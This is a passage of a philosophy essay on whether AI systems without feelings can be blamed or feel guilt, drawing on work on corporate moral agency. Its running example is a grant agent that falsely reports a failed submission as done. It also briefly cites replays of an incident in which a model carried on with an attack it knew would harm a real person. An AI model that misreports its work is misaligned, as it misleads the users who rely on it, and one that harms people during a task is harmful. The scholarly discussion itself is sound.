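Madva supports this with two thought experiments. One concerns Vera, who functions like anyone else but whose moral feelings are reversed, so that blame gives her a pleasant glow and praise stings. Madva thinks we should resent her less than other people for the wrongs she does, and infers that feelings affect how responsible someone is. He concedes that Vera is hard to conceive of, because people normally pursue what feels good and she would have to shun it without anyone noticing. Even if we can conceive of her, our leniency may only express sympathy. A judge can feel sorry for an embezzler whose wife has just died without thinking him any less responsible for the fraud.

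In one thought experiment, Zed is an ordinary man who has short spells without conscious experience, during which he talks and acts as usual. In a conversation you have long hoped for, he tells you with tears in his eyes that words cannot express how sorry he is. You later learn that he was having one of these spells. Madva thinks you might feel cheated and want to have the conversation again, and he doubts that Zed apologised at all.

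The strong intuition about Zed may depend on the fact that he was apologising. An apology is meant to express remorse, so it is incomplete without it, but a lie isn't meant to express any feeling. Suppose that during a spell Zed had told you he had posted your tax return, knowing he hadn't, to save himself the trouble. You probably wouldn't forgive the lie on learning about the spell. Madva can accept this, because he thinks every responsible agent must be capable of feeling but doubts that every blameworthy act requires some particular feeling. Zed does feel things between his spells, so we can't infer from his case whether something that never feels anything could be responsible for a lie. His case does give the researcher a reason to value the grant agent's apology less if the agent felt nothing, but much less reason to withdraw the complaint that prompted it.

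### Understanding a wrong

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) offers a reason for requiring feeling that relies less on intuitions about praise and blame. She calls algorithms a kind of functional moral zombie because they now make some of the decisions that moral agents make, such as whom to hire, but lack sentience, which she defines as the capacity to experience pleasure and pain. If someone asks a moral zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and it moves, Véliz doubts that it has responded to her reason, since it has never felt pain. She does not think an agent must have felt every kind of pain. People who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because they know what some pains are like.

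Véliz expects a machine without this knowledge to follow substitutes for moral reasons. A programmer who wants to keep it from causing suffering might tell it not to make people cry. The machine would then refuse to vaccinate children until the programmer added an exception, and each further unforeseen case would need another. Madva similarly asks how a zombie could be to blame for hurting someone's feelings if it does not understand what feelings are.

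Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that an agent without phenomenal consciousness could have the four capacities that moral agency most plausibly requires: acting intentionally, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and understanding morality. For understanding, Semler borrows a list of abilities from Alison Hills, none of which obviously involves feeling anything. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, explain it in her own words, and reach the right verdict about a new but similar case.

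Raffaele Rodogno objects that an agent without moral emotions would lack a proper concept of moral wrongness. He compares such an agent to a blind woman who has a device that identifies the colour of everything she touches. She can usually use colour words correctly, but he thinks she cannot grasp why certain colours make people calm or happy, because that depends on how the colours look. Semler replies that the woman still has the concept of red, and that she can learn from other people, or from neuroscience, how colours affect them. Similarly, an agent that has never been in pain can know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is usually wrong, and how pain changes what people do.

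People also understand many wrongs that their own experience does not help them imagine. Nobody knows what suffering is like for an octopus, but we can understand why it is wrong to cause it. Semler adds that someone who has only felt ordinary sadness may be wrong to think this tells her what depression is like.

These examples don't refute Véliz's requirement, because everyone in them has felt something. Semler admits this limitation, since there is no known case of moral understanding without any consciousness. Part of Semler's conclusion is therefore that the burden of proof falls on anyone who requires a minimum of feeling. They should explain why knowing that pain is bad is not enough, and how having felt a few pains helps someone understand wrongs that have little in common with those pains.

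Véliz's argument seems stronger for some wrongs than for others. Torture is wrong mainly because of the pain it causes, and someone who has never felt pain is plausibly missing something important about torture. The false report in the grant case was wrong because the researcher relied on it and lost her chance to file the application herself. It would have wronged her even if she had taken the news calmly. To understand that, the agent needs to grasp what it is to rely on someone's word, and it is not clear how having felt pain would help.

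Véliz also had simpler systems in mind. She wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and her examples include chess programs, spam filters and software that finds customers for expensive, low-quality colleges. A language model, however, often changes its answer or planned action when a user gives it a reason that its developers never thought of. That may fall short of understanding, but such a system can no longer be described well as a list of instructions and exceptions.

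### Being moved by a wrong

An agent could understand why lying is wrong and not care. Véliz thinks a machine without feelings would always be in this position. She follows David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act morally without passions. On her account, sentience gives people an "internal moral lab". They imagine what an action would do to someone, flinch at the thought of injury or take pleasure in the thought of benefit, and act accordingly. She writes that for a machine that feels nothing, values will be "items on a list", perhaps with a number attached to each.

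Hume's premise only partly supports Véliz's argument, because an agent might have desires that it does not feel. Of the theories of desire that Altehenger and colleagues considered, only the one that defines desires by pleasure and displeasure clearly requires feeling. Semler gives the example of Thea, who wants a marker to write on a whiteboard, and whose desire need not feel like anything to her. Semler also points out that most philosophers reject the view that people act only for their own pleasure. If someone can help a stranger because it is right, and not for the pleasure she expects afterwards, then moral motivation does not always depend on such feelings. An agent without feelings might have fewer selfish desires than a person, since it would not enjoy satisfying them.

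This shows at most that unfelt moral motivation is possible. Semler grants that human morality may depend on emotion, and that an agent without emotion would need something else to motivate it. Véliz denies that a programmed goal would be enough. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro predicted that advanced systems would have "drives" to protect and improve themselves, but Véliz considers the word misleading because human drives work through a felt pull. In her view, an agent can change course in response to a reason only if it can feel the pull of that reason.

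Evidence about people cannot easily settle whether the felt quality of emotions matters. Madva cites research on how much emotion contributes to human reasoning, and Levy accepts a good deal of it. Emotional signals make some options stand out and bias the choice between those that remain. But people often feel these signals, so it is hard to tell whether the feeling produces these effects or only accompanies whatever does. Madva notes that cases of people born insensitive to pain do not settle the question, because these people lack both the feeling of pain and access to information about it.

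Psychopaths raise the same difficulty. They can report what other people consider right and wrong, but this knowledge does not seem to motivate them. Véliz cites evidence that the psychopaths who tolerate pain best also tend to be the most callous, which would make sense if people understood others' pain through their own. But she acknowledges that psychopaths are sentient, so sentience is not enough for moral motivation. She suggests that moral emotions such as guilt and compassion, which are founded on sentience, may also be necessary. According to Semler, psychopaths may instead be moral agents who behave badly, or their failures may come from general problems in governing themselves.

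A machine that reliably acted on moral reasons would seem to be a counterexample to Véliz's claim. She allows that robots may one day have desires and values of their own, and says that sentience would be the cause, so she could reply that the machine must have become sentient. That reply is consistent, but it means that no machine's behaviour could count against her claim. Studying what the grant agent does when lying is easy would be a better way to find out whether it can be relied on to tell the truth.

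Some doubts about current systems have nothing to do with feeling. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue that these systems lack genuine agency because they operate within objectives that someone else programmed and cannot critically reflect on themselves, although future systems might. If that is right, the grant agent is not moved by the researcher's complaint in the way a person would be, and making it feel remorse would not change that.

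### Rawls and the sense of justice

The political philosopher John Rawls's account of moral capacity appears to leave out feeling. In *Political Liberalism*, he counts people as full and equal members of society because they have two "moral powers". One is the capacity for a sense of justice, which is the ability to understand and apply principles of justice and normally be moved by them to act. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of one's own good. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that an AI system without feelings could in principle have both powers, though they do not think any current system does.

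The difficult part of the first power is being moved by the principles of justice. Rawls requires citizens to act from these principles and not merely in accordance with them, which seems to call for the right kind of inner commitment. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask what purpose this requirement serves. Rawls wanted to exclude people who respect the principles only while it suits them, because a society of such people would fall apart once the balance of power shifted. A system that kept to the principles in every situation it might face, including when it would gain by breaking them, would not have this fault. Researchers could test for this, for instance by checking whether the system makes the same choices in a majority as in a minority.

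Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also appeal to Rawls's reason for defining persons as he did, which was to give a definition that citizens with very different religions and philosophies could all accept. Such a definition cannot depend on a disputed theory of desire or understanding. They cannot see what difference genuine understanding or feeling would make to a system's ability to cooperate if it keeps fair terms, justifies its actions to others and does its share of the work. This is their answer to a critic who might say that a machine's understanding is an imitation, as sparkling wine is an imitation of champagne.

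Rawls's earlier work suggests an answer, because it links having a sense of justice to being liable to guilt, resentment and indignation, the three attitudes that Strawson made central to responsibility. In *The Sense of Justice*, Rawls (1963) set out to show how Rousseau could have been right that the sense of justice is "a true sentiment of the heart" and not the work of the understanding alone. He described three stages of moral development, each with its own kind of guilt, starting with guilt toward authority, and held that people who never did what justice requires would be incapable of resentment and indignation. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) still discussed the moral sentiments in the chapter on the sense of justice. *John Rawls and Liberal Guilt* describes guilt feelings as cornerstones of the sense of justice in that book.

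Howells-Whitaker and Lazar rely on *Political Liberalism* and expect that at least some of their arguments would fail on the account in *A Theory of Justice*. But they note that even Rawls's later conception of the person includes features of moral motivation besides the two moral powers, and they assume that anything with the powers would have these features too. That assumption needs more defence, because a system can comply very reliably with the requirements of justice without any counterpart of guilt. For example, one mechanism they suggest for producing a commitment to justice is software that monitors an agent and intercepts the unjust actions it proposes. If the software missed an unjust action, the agent might not register that it had done anything wrong or had anything to put right. The software would constrain the agent without giving it a sense of justice as Rawls first described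 it.

This is a gap in their argument, but it does not prove that a sense of justice requires feeling. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that the Stoics identified emotions with accepting certain evaluative claims, and that Martha Nussbaum defines emotions by their evaluative content rather than how they feel, though she grants that people typically feel them. Rawls similarly denied that characteristic sensations, such as a tight stomach, are necessary or sufficient for someone to feel guilty or indignant in a particular instance. He thought it is often enough that she sincerely says she feels guilty and can give the right kind of explanation. But he was writing about human beings, who have sensations on other occasions, so his view does not settle whether something that had never felt anything could sincerely say it felt guilty. His link between justice and guilt therefore supports requiring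 an artificial person to be liable to guilt, resentment and indignation, but leaves open whether it would have to feel them.

### Deserving blame

Even a system that had a sense of justice might not deserve blame for acting unjustly. Véliz argues that punishing a robot would be "mere staging". Locking it in a cell would not punish it, because nobody can punish something that feels nothing and values nothing.

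Those are two conditions, and a system might meet only one of them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an agent without feelings could still have ends of its own, and be better or worse off depending on how far it achieved them. They compare it to an artist devoted to her work and unconcerned with her own happiness. Suppose an AI system's main aim is scientific discovery, and a court takes away the computing time it uses for research. The system would not feel the loss, but the court would have set back something it valued, which looks more like a punishment than locking a robot in a cell does. Véliz would deny that the system valued anything, since she thinks only beings that feel can value. But that claim is part of the dispute about motivation, and the point about punishment gives it no further support.

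Madva asks how anyone could be owed praise without being able to feel what it is like to receive it. But people can deserve praise that gives them no pleasure. A firefighter too depressed to enjoy anything deserves as much praise for rescuing a child as a cheerful colleague would. Madva could reply that the firefighter still has other feelings and that something is still at stake for her. Semler holds that an agent without consciousness can be praiseworthy when it helps a stranger because helping is right, even though praising it could not make it happy.

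Someone who deserves blame might deserve an unfavourable judgment and the changes in other people's conduct that follow from it, such as a loss of trust. Or she might deserve to suffer, by feeling guilty or by being hurt when others reproach her. Only the second claim clearly requires a capacity for feeling. If a system cannot suffer, nothing that happens to it could count as getting the suffering it deserves. The example of a bankrupt, who can owe money he is unable to pay, does not show that such a system could still deserve to suffer, because we know what it would be for the bankrupt to pay.

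Much therefore depends on whether blame includes the thought that the wrongdoer ought to suffer. Resentment often comes with that thought. At her angriest, the researcher may want the agent to feel terrible about the deadline, and that wish is misplaced if the agent cannot feel anything. But she may also resent it simply for treating her as someone it was all right to deceive. Whether she is right about that depends on what the agent did and why. If Hieronymi is right that most of blame's force comes from a judgment of this kind, what is left of her resentment may still be worth calling blame.

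Semler makes a similar point by imagining a zombie that has harmed someone. It knows that it acted wrongly, can explain why, and offers to compensate the victim. Semler sees no good reason to deny that the zombie is responsible merely because it does not know what being harmed feels like. Semler accepts that this will not persuade philosophers who put emotions at the centre of responsibility, as Strawson and Shoemaker do, and that they may even take it as a reason to prefer their own theories.

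Most people seem to side with those philosophers. Madva reports a 2015 study by Shepherd, who asked participants to imagine humanoid machines that behaved just like human beings. Participants tended to say that machines without any conscious sensation had no free will and were not morally responsible for acting badly, but they held conscious machines responsible. These answers suggest that the ordinary idea of responsibility includes feeling, but they do not show why. Participants may have assumed that an unfeeling machine could not really understand what it was doing, that it could not care, or that there would be no point in blaming it.

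Another difficulty is that nobody can observe sentience from the outside. In *Moral Zombies*, a summary of Véliz's paper, Barrow (2022) objects that this makes sentience an awkward condition for a practical matter like liability. Véliz answers that nobody can prove rocks are not sentient either, and puts the burden of proof on those who think algorithms are sentient. Barrow thinks the comparison fails because algorithms affect the world independently of the people who designed them, so a mistake about them could do much more harm.

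The difficulty does not refute the requirement, since courts also have to decide whether a defendant meant to kill, which nobody can observe directly. But people's behavior usually gives evidence of their intentions, whereas a zombie by definition behaves exactly as a feeling person would. If all blame required sentience, the researcher could not know whether to blame the grant agent until someone had found a way to tell whether it was sentient, which is one of the hardest problems in philosophy. If only deserved suffering requires sentience, she needs to know whether the agent is sentient only if she wants to make it suffer. She can complain to it and stop trusting it without knowing, provided that it can recognize her complaint and act on it.

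## Whether functional equivalents of indignation and guilt would be enough

People get angry at companies, although hardly anyone thinks companies feel anything. This anger may make sense if a company can have functional equivalents of emotions, states with the same causes and effects as emotions, whether or not anyone feels them. If functional equivalents of indignation and guilt are enough for a company to be accountable, they might also be enough for an AI system that has no feelings.

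Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, make the fullest case that companies can have functional equivalents of indignation and guilt. They imagine Acme, a manufacturer of industrial chemicals that aims to make a profit and to be environmentally responsible. Its board votes to start producing steel additives. The directors needn't care about steel or the environment themselves, because they reason from Acme's commitments, and the employees carry out the decision whatever they privately think of it. Björnsson and Hess conclude that these commitments belong to Acme and do for it what beliefs, desires and intentions do for a person.

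They then treat emotions in the same way. They describe indignation and guilt by their causes and effects, pick out the parts that moral agency might need, and argue that an organisation can have those parts. They call the result "moral equivalents" of the emotions, which leaves open whether guilt in the full sense includes something more. They claim only that if companies can have equivalents of belief and desire, they can also have equivalents of guilt and indignation. They accept that some readers will find corporate guilt so implausible that they conclude companies are not agents at all. Altehenger and colleagues think a self-driving taxi can want things, and anyone who agrees faces a similar choice about machines.

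### What indignation and guilt do

Björnsson and Hess list five features of indignation:

1. The indignant person believes that someone is to blame for something bad, because it came from his ill will or lack of proper regard.
2. Her attention is on his responsibility for it.
3. She is angry with him, and this prepares her to act aggressively.
4. She is disposed to hold him responsible by expressing her anger, openly distancing herself from him or punishing him. This disposition weakens if he shows guilt and a willingness to change, and grows stronger if he doesn't.
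5. She feels that her reaction is justified by what he did, and the reaction is at least partly direct, meaning that she doesn't have it mainly as a way of achieving something.

The assistant in the data case would have an equivalent of the fourth feature if it pressed the user harder when she dismissed its rebuke, and relented once she offered to tell her co-authors.

Guilt has six features, which largely mirror those of indignation. Björnsson and Hess illustrate them by continuing the story. A competitor, B-Corp, publishes detailed evidence that Acme's new production line has polluted the river next to its plant. Acme investigates and finds that the accusation may well be true.

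| Feature of guilt | What Acme does | What might count in the grant agent |
|---|---|---|
| Believing that one is to blame for something bad, because of one's own ill will or lack of regard | The board votes that Acme is responsible for the pollution | It represents the false report as a wrong it did to the researcher |
| Attending to one's responsibility | A consultant looks for what contributed to the pollution | It takes the false report into account when it decides what to do next |
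| Sadness and regret, perhaps with anger at oneself, and a readiness to submit | Acme reprimands the managers in charge and becomes almost obsequious on other environmental issues | It criticises its own conduct and defers to her about how to put things right |
| A disposition to express these feelings, accept harsh treatment, and compensate victims or do penance | Acme apologises, donates to environmental causes and starts an expensive clean-up | It apologises, accepts that she will check all its work, and asks the funder for an extension |
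| A disposition to change one's ways and to show that one is willing to | Acme addresses the causes of the pollution, and its staff become more careful | It reports failed submissions from then on |
| Feeling that all this is appropriate, and reacting at least partly without strategy | Acme holds that this is what one does when one is responsible for harm, even at a cost | It would do the same if nobody could find out |

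None of Acme's employees has to feel guilty for this to happen. Some may think the accusation is false and still carry out the clean-up. Others may become more careful, and if their colleagues tolerate or encourage this, it can become normal at Acme without anyone planning it.

Acme's consultants then discover that B-Corp polluted the river and accused Acme to avoid blame. Acme withdraws its apologies and publishes the findings, and its departments propose increasingly severe retaliation as B-Corp denies everything. Björnsson and Hess call this the equivalent of indignation, though in Strawson's terms it is closer to resentment, because B-Corp wronged Acme itself. In *Corporations, Moral Agency, and Reactive Attitudes*, LeBar (2019) objects that members of a moral community also react to wrongs done to other people. He borrows Wallace's example of feeling indignant at a report of Robert Mugabe's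 horrific rule, and finds it hard to imagine a company having an equivalent reaction.

This objection matters for the data case, where the user wronged her co-authors and not the assistant. But Björnsson and Hess's account also covers non-governmental organisations, and some exist to respond to wrongs done to strangers. A human rights organisation may condemn a government for torturing prisoners whom none of its staff have met, intensify its campaign when the government denies the torture, and ease off when the government admits it and releases the prisoners. This behaviour looks like an equivalent of indignation on someone else's behalf.

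The story about Acme's guilt has a more serious gap. The board decides that Acme is responsible for the pollution, but the first feature of guilt also includes the belief that the harm came from ill will or a lack of regard. Hormio (2024) argues in *Collective Agents as Moral Actors* that Acme accepts responsibility only in a "polluter-pays" way, which raises no question of blame or guilt. On this reading, Acme's apology follows automatically from a finding about what caused the harm. Hormio compares this to having a robot deal with workplace bullying.

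Björnsson and Hess could close the gap by adding to their Acme example. Acme's production line lacked safety measures that would have protected the river, and the board could find that Acme left them out because it cared too little about the river. The grant agent would need something similar, because a log entry recording a failed upload is not equivalent to the belief that the agent deceived someone who was relying on it.

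### Reacting to the wrong itself

Björnsson and Hess take from Strawson and Darwall the requirement that these reactions be partly non-strategic. Your indignation with someone will probably fade if you learn that he could not have known what he was doing. If you learn instead that confronting him would only provoke him, you may say nothing, but you will be no less indignant. Guilt should likewise respond to one's responsibility for a wrong. A company that apologises only because its lawyers expect this to reduce the damages does not have an equivalent of guilt, even if its apology is generous.

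Björnsson and Hess do not deny that companies care about their image, but they distinguish the origin of a commitment from its present role. Acme may have first adopted its policy of taking responsibility partly to protect its reputation, but it may now follow the policy even when doing so is expensive. Similarly, humans may have evolved to feel guilt because it was useful, but someone who apologises to a friend is not usually thinking about that.

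The distinction also applies to AI systems, since developers train them with rewards. A model may have learned to apologise because graders preferred replies that contained apologies, but it doesn't follow that it now apologises to please anyone. However, a model could also meet the requirement that its response be non-strategic by apologising whenever a user sounds upset, without pursuing any goal, and this habit would have nothing to do with guilt. Björnsson and Hess avoid this problem by requiring that the recognition of responsibility directly trigger the response.

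Björnsson and Hess accept that moral agency may also require something that does two jobs emotions do in people, both of which they find in Russell's work. Emotions motivate people to act on moral considerations for reasons other than fear of punishment, and they keep people's attention on those considerations when other things compete for it. Acme can do the first job through policies, assigned tasks, training and its internal culture. For the second, it can hire people who are good at spotting likely violations of its standards, and use their warnings in its decisions as it uses other experts' profit forecasts. Björnsson and Hess think that if Acme can do both jobs, sceptics have to explain what else the feeling is needed for.

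Hormio doubts that existing procedures can keep a company's attention on the right things when a wrong is new. For example, someone has to recognise a new form of cyberbullying as bullying before any policy mentions it. Hormio thinks this takes open moral deliberation, and doubts that a company would spend time on such deliberation if none of its members were moved by guilt.

This is a good objection to a company run entirely from a rulebook, but it applies less well to language models, which can often explain what is wrong with conduct that no rule describes. They may instead fail to act on what they know. In the replays of the July 2026 incident, Claude Mythos 5 could usually say, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person, but this knowledge did little to stop it during the task. The model would have needed something to make it act on that knowledge at the right moment, which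 is what Björnsson and Hess think guilt does for people.

### Remorse and forgiveness

Shoemaker accepts that companies can have a functional equivalent of guilt, but he thinks angry blame seeks remorse, and that remorse has no functional equivalent. He was living in New Orleans in 2010 when an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed eleven workers and caused a massive oil spill. People there were angry with BP but struggled to find a proper target for their anger. Some boycotted BP petrol stations, but BP had sold these years earlier, so the boycott harmed the small businesses that owned them. Shoemaker thinks people were frustrated because two convincing ideas seem to conflict: BP was blameworthy, and nobody could properly direct angry blame at it.

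Shoemaker works out what people want when they angrily blame someone by looking at what leads them to stop and forgive. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to forgive someone who admits fault, apologises, pays compensation or promises to change, but that sincere remorse predicts forgiveness best by far. Shoemaker defines remorse as "the painful acknowledgment of what I did to you from your perspective". Guilt moves people to repair a relationship, whereas remorse makes them go over the damage again and again. A company can make repairs, but Shoemaker thinks nothing in a company could take the place of remorse, because remorse consists in seeing and feeling the harm as the victim did, not in any behaviour that results.

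The research on forgiveness supports only a weaker claim. Victims can respond only to what they take to be remorse, so the findings show what victims want to believe about the person who wronged them. Shoemaker says people would withdraw their forgiveness if they found out the remorse was fake, which is probably true. But someone who fakes remorse usually doesn't care about what he did and wants something from his victim, and that alone is a good reason to stop forgiving him. Finding out that someone had taken the harm seriously in every other way but had not felt remorse would be very different.

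Björnsson puts a similar objection to Shoemaker. Suppose BP writes to the people it harmed, shows that it understands their outrage, brings in independent experts, repairs what it can, and holds regular meetings about what it might have done differently, and not just to stop people complaining. Björnsson asks what remorse would add. Shoemaker replies that these are all decisions and actions, which in human exchanges are only signs of the emotional acknowledgement that angry blame demands. If he began to doubt that BP's apology was sincere, he would have nothing more to find out, because BP has no emotions that could settle the question.

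Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm, in *Relationships, Authority, and Reasons*, answer that nobody can be certain of another person's sincerity either, and that the best anyone can hope for is a credible signal. This doesn't fully answer Shoemaker's point that in BP's case there is no fact to be uncertain about. A better answer is that the non-strategic requirement supplies such a fact. If an internal memo showed that BP planned to stop the safety meetings once newspapers lost interest, the public would learn that its apology was insincere without learning anything about its feelings. Similarly, the grant agent might apologise because it recognises that it misled the researcher, or because it tends to soothe annoyed users. The researcher could look for evidence of which it was in the agent's later behaviour, and AI researchers might find some inside the model.

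At the end of his article, Shoemaker concedes that sincerity may matter more than the feeling of remorse, and that remorse may just be how humans signal it. He cites Robert Frank's theory that emotions are commitment devices, which lead people to act against their short-term interests and so show others that they can be trusted. A company could build its own commitment device, a response that starts automatically whenever the company does wrong and costs too much to count as an ordinary business expense. Shoemaker thinks this could give companies some accountability, though they would have to do much more than they do now.

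It would be harder to build such a device into an AI system. If the grant agent's developer promised to pay users a large sum for every false report, the cost would show that the developer was serious. It would be little evidence of the agent's seriousness unless the agent also had something to lose. The AI system devoted to scientific discovery, which values its computing time, might be able to make its own commitment by putting some of that time at risk, but an agent that files forms for other people probably could not.

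### Answerable but not accountable

Shoemaker's own solution to the puzzle about BP is that there are three kinds of responsibility and companies have only some of them. He connects each kind with a capacity and a pair of emotional responses.

| Sense of responsibility | Capacity it requires | Fitting responses |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Having a character, made up of what one cares about | Admiration and disdain |
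| Answerability | Judging the worth of reasons | Approval and disapproval; in one's own case, pride and regret |
| Accountability | Regard for others, which depends on empathy | Gratitude and anger |

Someone can have one of these capacities without the others. A psychopath may deserve disdain, but not anger, for his cruelty, because he cannot empathise. Companies can weigh reasons, make decisions and explain them, so Shoemaker thinks they are answerable. People can disapprove of what a company did, demand its reasons and protest until it changes its policy. But Shoemaker thinks companies are not accountable, because they cannot take up another person's perspective and feel what she feels.

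If the grant agent has no feelings, Shoemaker's theory implies that the researcher should treat it the same way. She could ask why it told her the application had been submitted, disapprove of the answer and insist that it report failures in future, but anger would be inappropriate. These responses would give her most of what she needs in practice.

The theory is less satisfying when an organisation does something terrible. Suppose a company discovers a faulty valve and leaves it in place because compensating the families of dead workers would cost less than replacing it. Disapproval of the company's poor judgment seems too weak a response when the company treated the workers' lives as an expense. Shoemaker is discussing cases in which the decision emerged from the company's procedures and no individual is to blame, so he cannot reply that the families should be angry with the managers. The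 families would then have nobody to be angry with, although someone seems to have shown their relatives contempt. Björnsson and Hess can say that the company showed them contempt, because its decision gave the workers' lives far too little weight.

### Whether somebody has to feel it

Amy Sepinwall, a professor at the Wharton School, goes further than Shoemaker and denies that companies can have even guilt. She says in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Amy Sepinwall on Blame Emotion and the Corporation* that blame makes sense only when its target can experience guilt, and that guilt requires feelings. She would still allow the law to punish companies, either to deter wrongdoing or because a company is the project of managers who do deserve blame. Her view resembles the argument from address, but she also stresses the punitive side of blame. Morrison and colleagues report that she attributes this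 side to the negative judgment blame contains and the agonising self-reflection it causes.

Björnsson and Hess have two answers to the demand that guilt be painful. The first is that pain matters to an indignant person because it is disruptive and unwanted, and that corporate guilt is disruptive and unwanted too. When Acme tries to change its values, the new values conflict with habits it built on the old ones, and Acme has a motive to end the conflict. They think this can satisfy the retributive side of indignation as well as pain can. That is hard to believe, because someone who wants Acme to suffer for poisoning a river is unlikely to be satisfied that its new policies clash with its old procedures. Their second answer, that painful guilt is not strictly necessary and an agent with the right motives and attention is already a proper object of indignation, is better.

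LeBar gives an example of an apology in which feeling mattered. During the Second World War, Mitsubishi forced James Murphy, an American prisoner of war, to work in a copper mine under horrific conditions. When the Japanese ambassador offered a general apology in 2009, Murphy and many other former prisoners turned their backs and left the room. In 2015, seven Mitsubishi executives met him in private, apologised for specific mistreatment and bowed to him. One of them spoke of "a pained sense of ethical responsibility as a fellow human being". Murphy said afterwards, "I wasn't expecting so much feeling to be put into it."

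LeBar thinks Björnsson and Hess overlook what the executives' feelings did for Murphy. Whether anyone felt remorse mattered to Murphy, who received the apology, even if it made no difference to Mitsubishi, and LeBar doubts that a functional equivalent could have achieved the same reconciliation. His own proposal develops an idea from Peter French, an early defender of corporate moral agency. Mitsubishi's decision procedures authorised the executives to represent it, so their remorse counted as the company's. On this view, a company can have reactive attitudes, but only because particular human beings have them on its behalf.

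The example shows that feeling can help an apology succeed, but not that blame requires a target that feels. The former prisoners had blamed Mitsubishi for decades before any of its executives apologised, and they were surely right to. Despite the executives' feelings, there is also some doubt about the company's motives, since LeBar reports that Mitsubishi was willing to apologise only if it could be sure that Murphy would accept. A company can have strategic reasons for authorising people who feel genuine remorse to apologise, so their remorse doesn't guarantee that the company's own response is the direct kind that Björnsson and Hess require.

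In *Zombies Incorporated*, Leffler argues that companies only mimic agents, because they lack felt experience and therefore have no mental states. Leffler adds that it seems acceptable to shut down a coal company that pollutes too much and spreads misinformation about the climate, whereas killing a person for the same misdeeds would be outrageous. Leffler infers that companies are at best "notable" and not "respectable", meaning that people may take account of them in whatever way suits human interests.

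Leffler says that this argument has little effect on companies' status as moral agents. If a company has functional equivalents of the abilities that responsibility requires, it may be apt to praise or blame it, even though nobody owes it respect. The same distinction would let the researcher blame the grant agent without first deciding whether she owes it anything.

### Taking a complaint seriously

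Morrison and colleagues ask what a company would need in order to respond properly to other people's moral demands. They start from Darwall's idea of second-personal competence, the ability to recognise demands that others have the authority to make and to respond to them appropriately, and they describe this ability in functional terms. They set three conditions:

1. Other people can form reactive attitudes toward the company.
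2. People can start a dialogue with the company by expressing those attitudes to it.
3. The company can acknowledge other people's moral authority. It must be able to treat their complaints as reasons because of who makes them, examine its own conduct as another person would, and then either justify what it did or make amends and change.

They do not claim that any actual company meets all three.

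The second condition is harder to meet for a company than for a person, because nobody can walk up to a company and speak to it. In 2017, after United Airlines had a passenger, David Dao, forcibly removed from a flight, Twitter users mentioned the airline 1.2 million times in one day. Morrison and colleagues argue that such comments are addressed to a company only if it has a process for bringing them to its decision-makers, so hiring someone to read them is not enough.

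An AI system seems to have the opposite difficulty. The researcher can complain to the grant agent at any time and get a reply within seconds, but her complaint may affect nothing outside that conversation. If the agent has no lasting memory and its developer never learns of the complaint, whatever determines how the agent treats her next application will not have changed. She is then in much the same position as a customer whose angry message reaches only the employee who reads Twitter.

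Morrison and colleagues illustrate the third condition with an imaginary charity, ImpactCo, which runs schools in poor countries. When it learns that a staff member has sexually abused pupils, it covers up the abuse to protect its funding and long-term mission. ImpactCo can reason and choose between goals, but its culture allows it to consider the victims only as a possible threat to its mission, so it fails to acknowledge their authority. An AI system trained to keep users satisfied could have the same defect. It might respond to every complaint promptly and politely, but only because complaints are evidence of dissatisfaction. It would then treat the researcher's justified complaint no differently from an unjustified one made in the same tone.

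### What companies get from their people

A company must be able to examine its own conduct as another person would, but it is not obvious how it could. Morrison and colleagues think the best argument is that the company's members can do this and its procedures can combine their judgments. They add that a diverse board may do it better than any one person.

Other defenders of corporate responsibility also appeal to the people within companies. Their examples include Acme, which hires employees who understand guilt and responsibility, and Mitsubishi, which had executives who could feel remorse. Hormio explicitly argues that a company can take moral positions of its own and be fully responsible for them, but only because its members are moral agents who can recognise new moral considerations and feel moved by them. An AI system has no such members, so the argument from corporations cannot simply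 be repeated for AI, even though companies and AI systems may both lack feelings of their own.

How much this difference matters depends on what the people contribute. LeBar's account requires them to have feelings, and nothing in an AI system corresponds to that. The grant agent's developer could send an employee to apologise to the researcher, and the employee might feel real remorse, but on LeBar's account that remorse would count as the developer's, not the agent's.

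Björnsson and Hess's account of corporate guilt requires only skill and cooperation from employees. If Acme replaced its staff one at a time with AI agents that noticed moral problems and carried out its policies as well as the people did, then on this account Acme should still be capable of guilt after the last person left. Anyone who thinks it would lose the capacity at some point probably believes that the employees' feelings mattered all along. Björnsson and Hess could reply that people really doubt whether the AI agents would be as good as the staff at noticing moral problems. That doubt would be a reason to reject the replacements without requiring feelings in principle.

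Language models also get a great deal from people, because they learn from text written by people who have felt guilty and indignant. This could give them much of the understanding that Acme gets by hiring, but it is less clear that it gives them the motivation. An employee who worries about the river may keep raising the subject at meetings until someone listens. A model trained on thousands of descriptions of such people can describe what they do, but it may not do the same itself.

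Hormio suggests that AI might eventually count as a "moral actor", an agent that can maintain and express its own moral positions. Companies become moral actors through their members' ability to respond to moral arguments, so an AI system would presumably need that ability itself. LeBar similarly allows that an android like Data, from *Star Trek*, might have something like remorse, implemented in silicon. He wrote in 2019 that nobody yet understood what that would involve.

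Companies also have practical advantages that most AI systems lack. Acme has money to pay for the clean-up, keeps records of what it did, and can rewrite its own policies. The grant agent probably has no money, may not remember the researcher, and depends on its developer for any lasting change in its behaviour. It could recognise that it had wronged her and still be unable to compensate her or avoid repeating the wrong, which are two of the main things guilt leads people to do. Developers could provide some of what is missing, for example by giving an agent a lasting memory and a budget for correcting its mistakes.

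In one respect, an AI system might come closer to human guilt than a company does. Acme's belief that it is responsible could consist of little more than a board resolution and the instructions that follow from it, and many employees might never read either. If a language model represented its own fault internally, that same state could directly affect everything it wrote in the rest of the conversation, including how it treated the person it had wronged. Acme has to coordinate hundreds of people to achieve the same effect.

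## What language models have that resembles indignation and guilt

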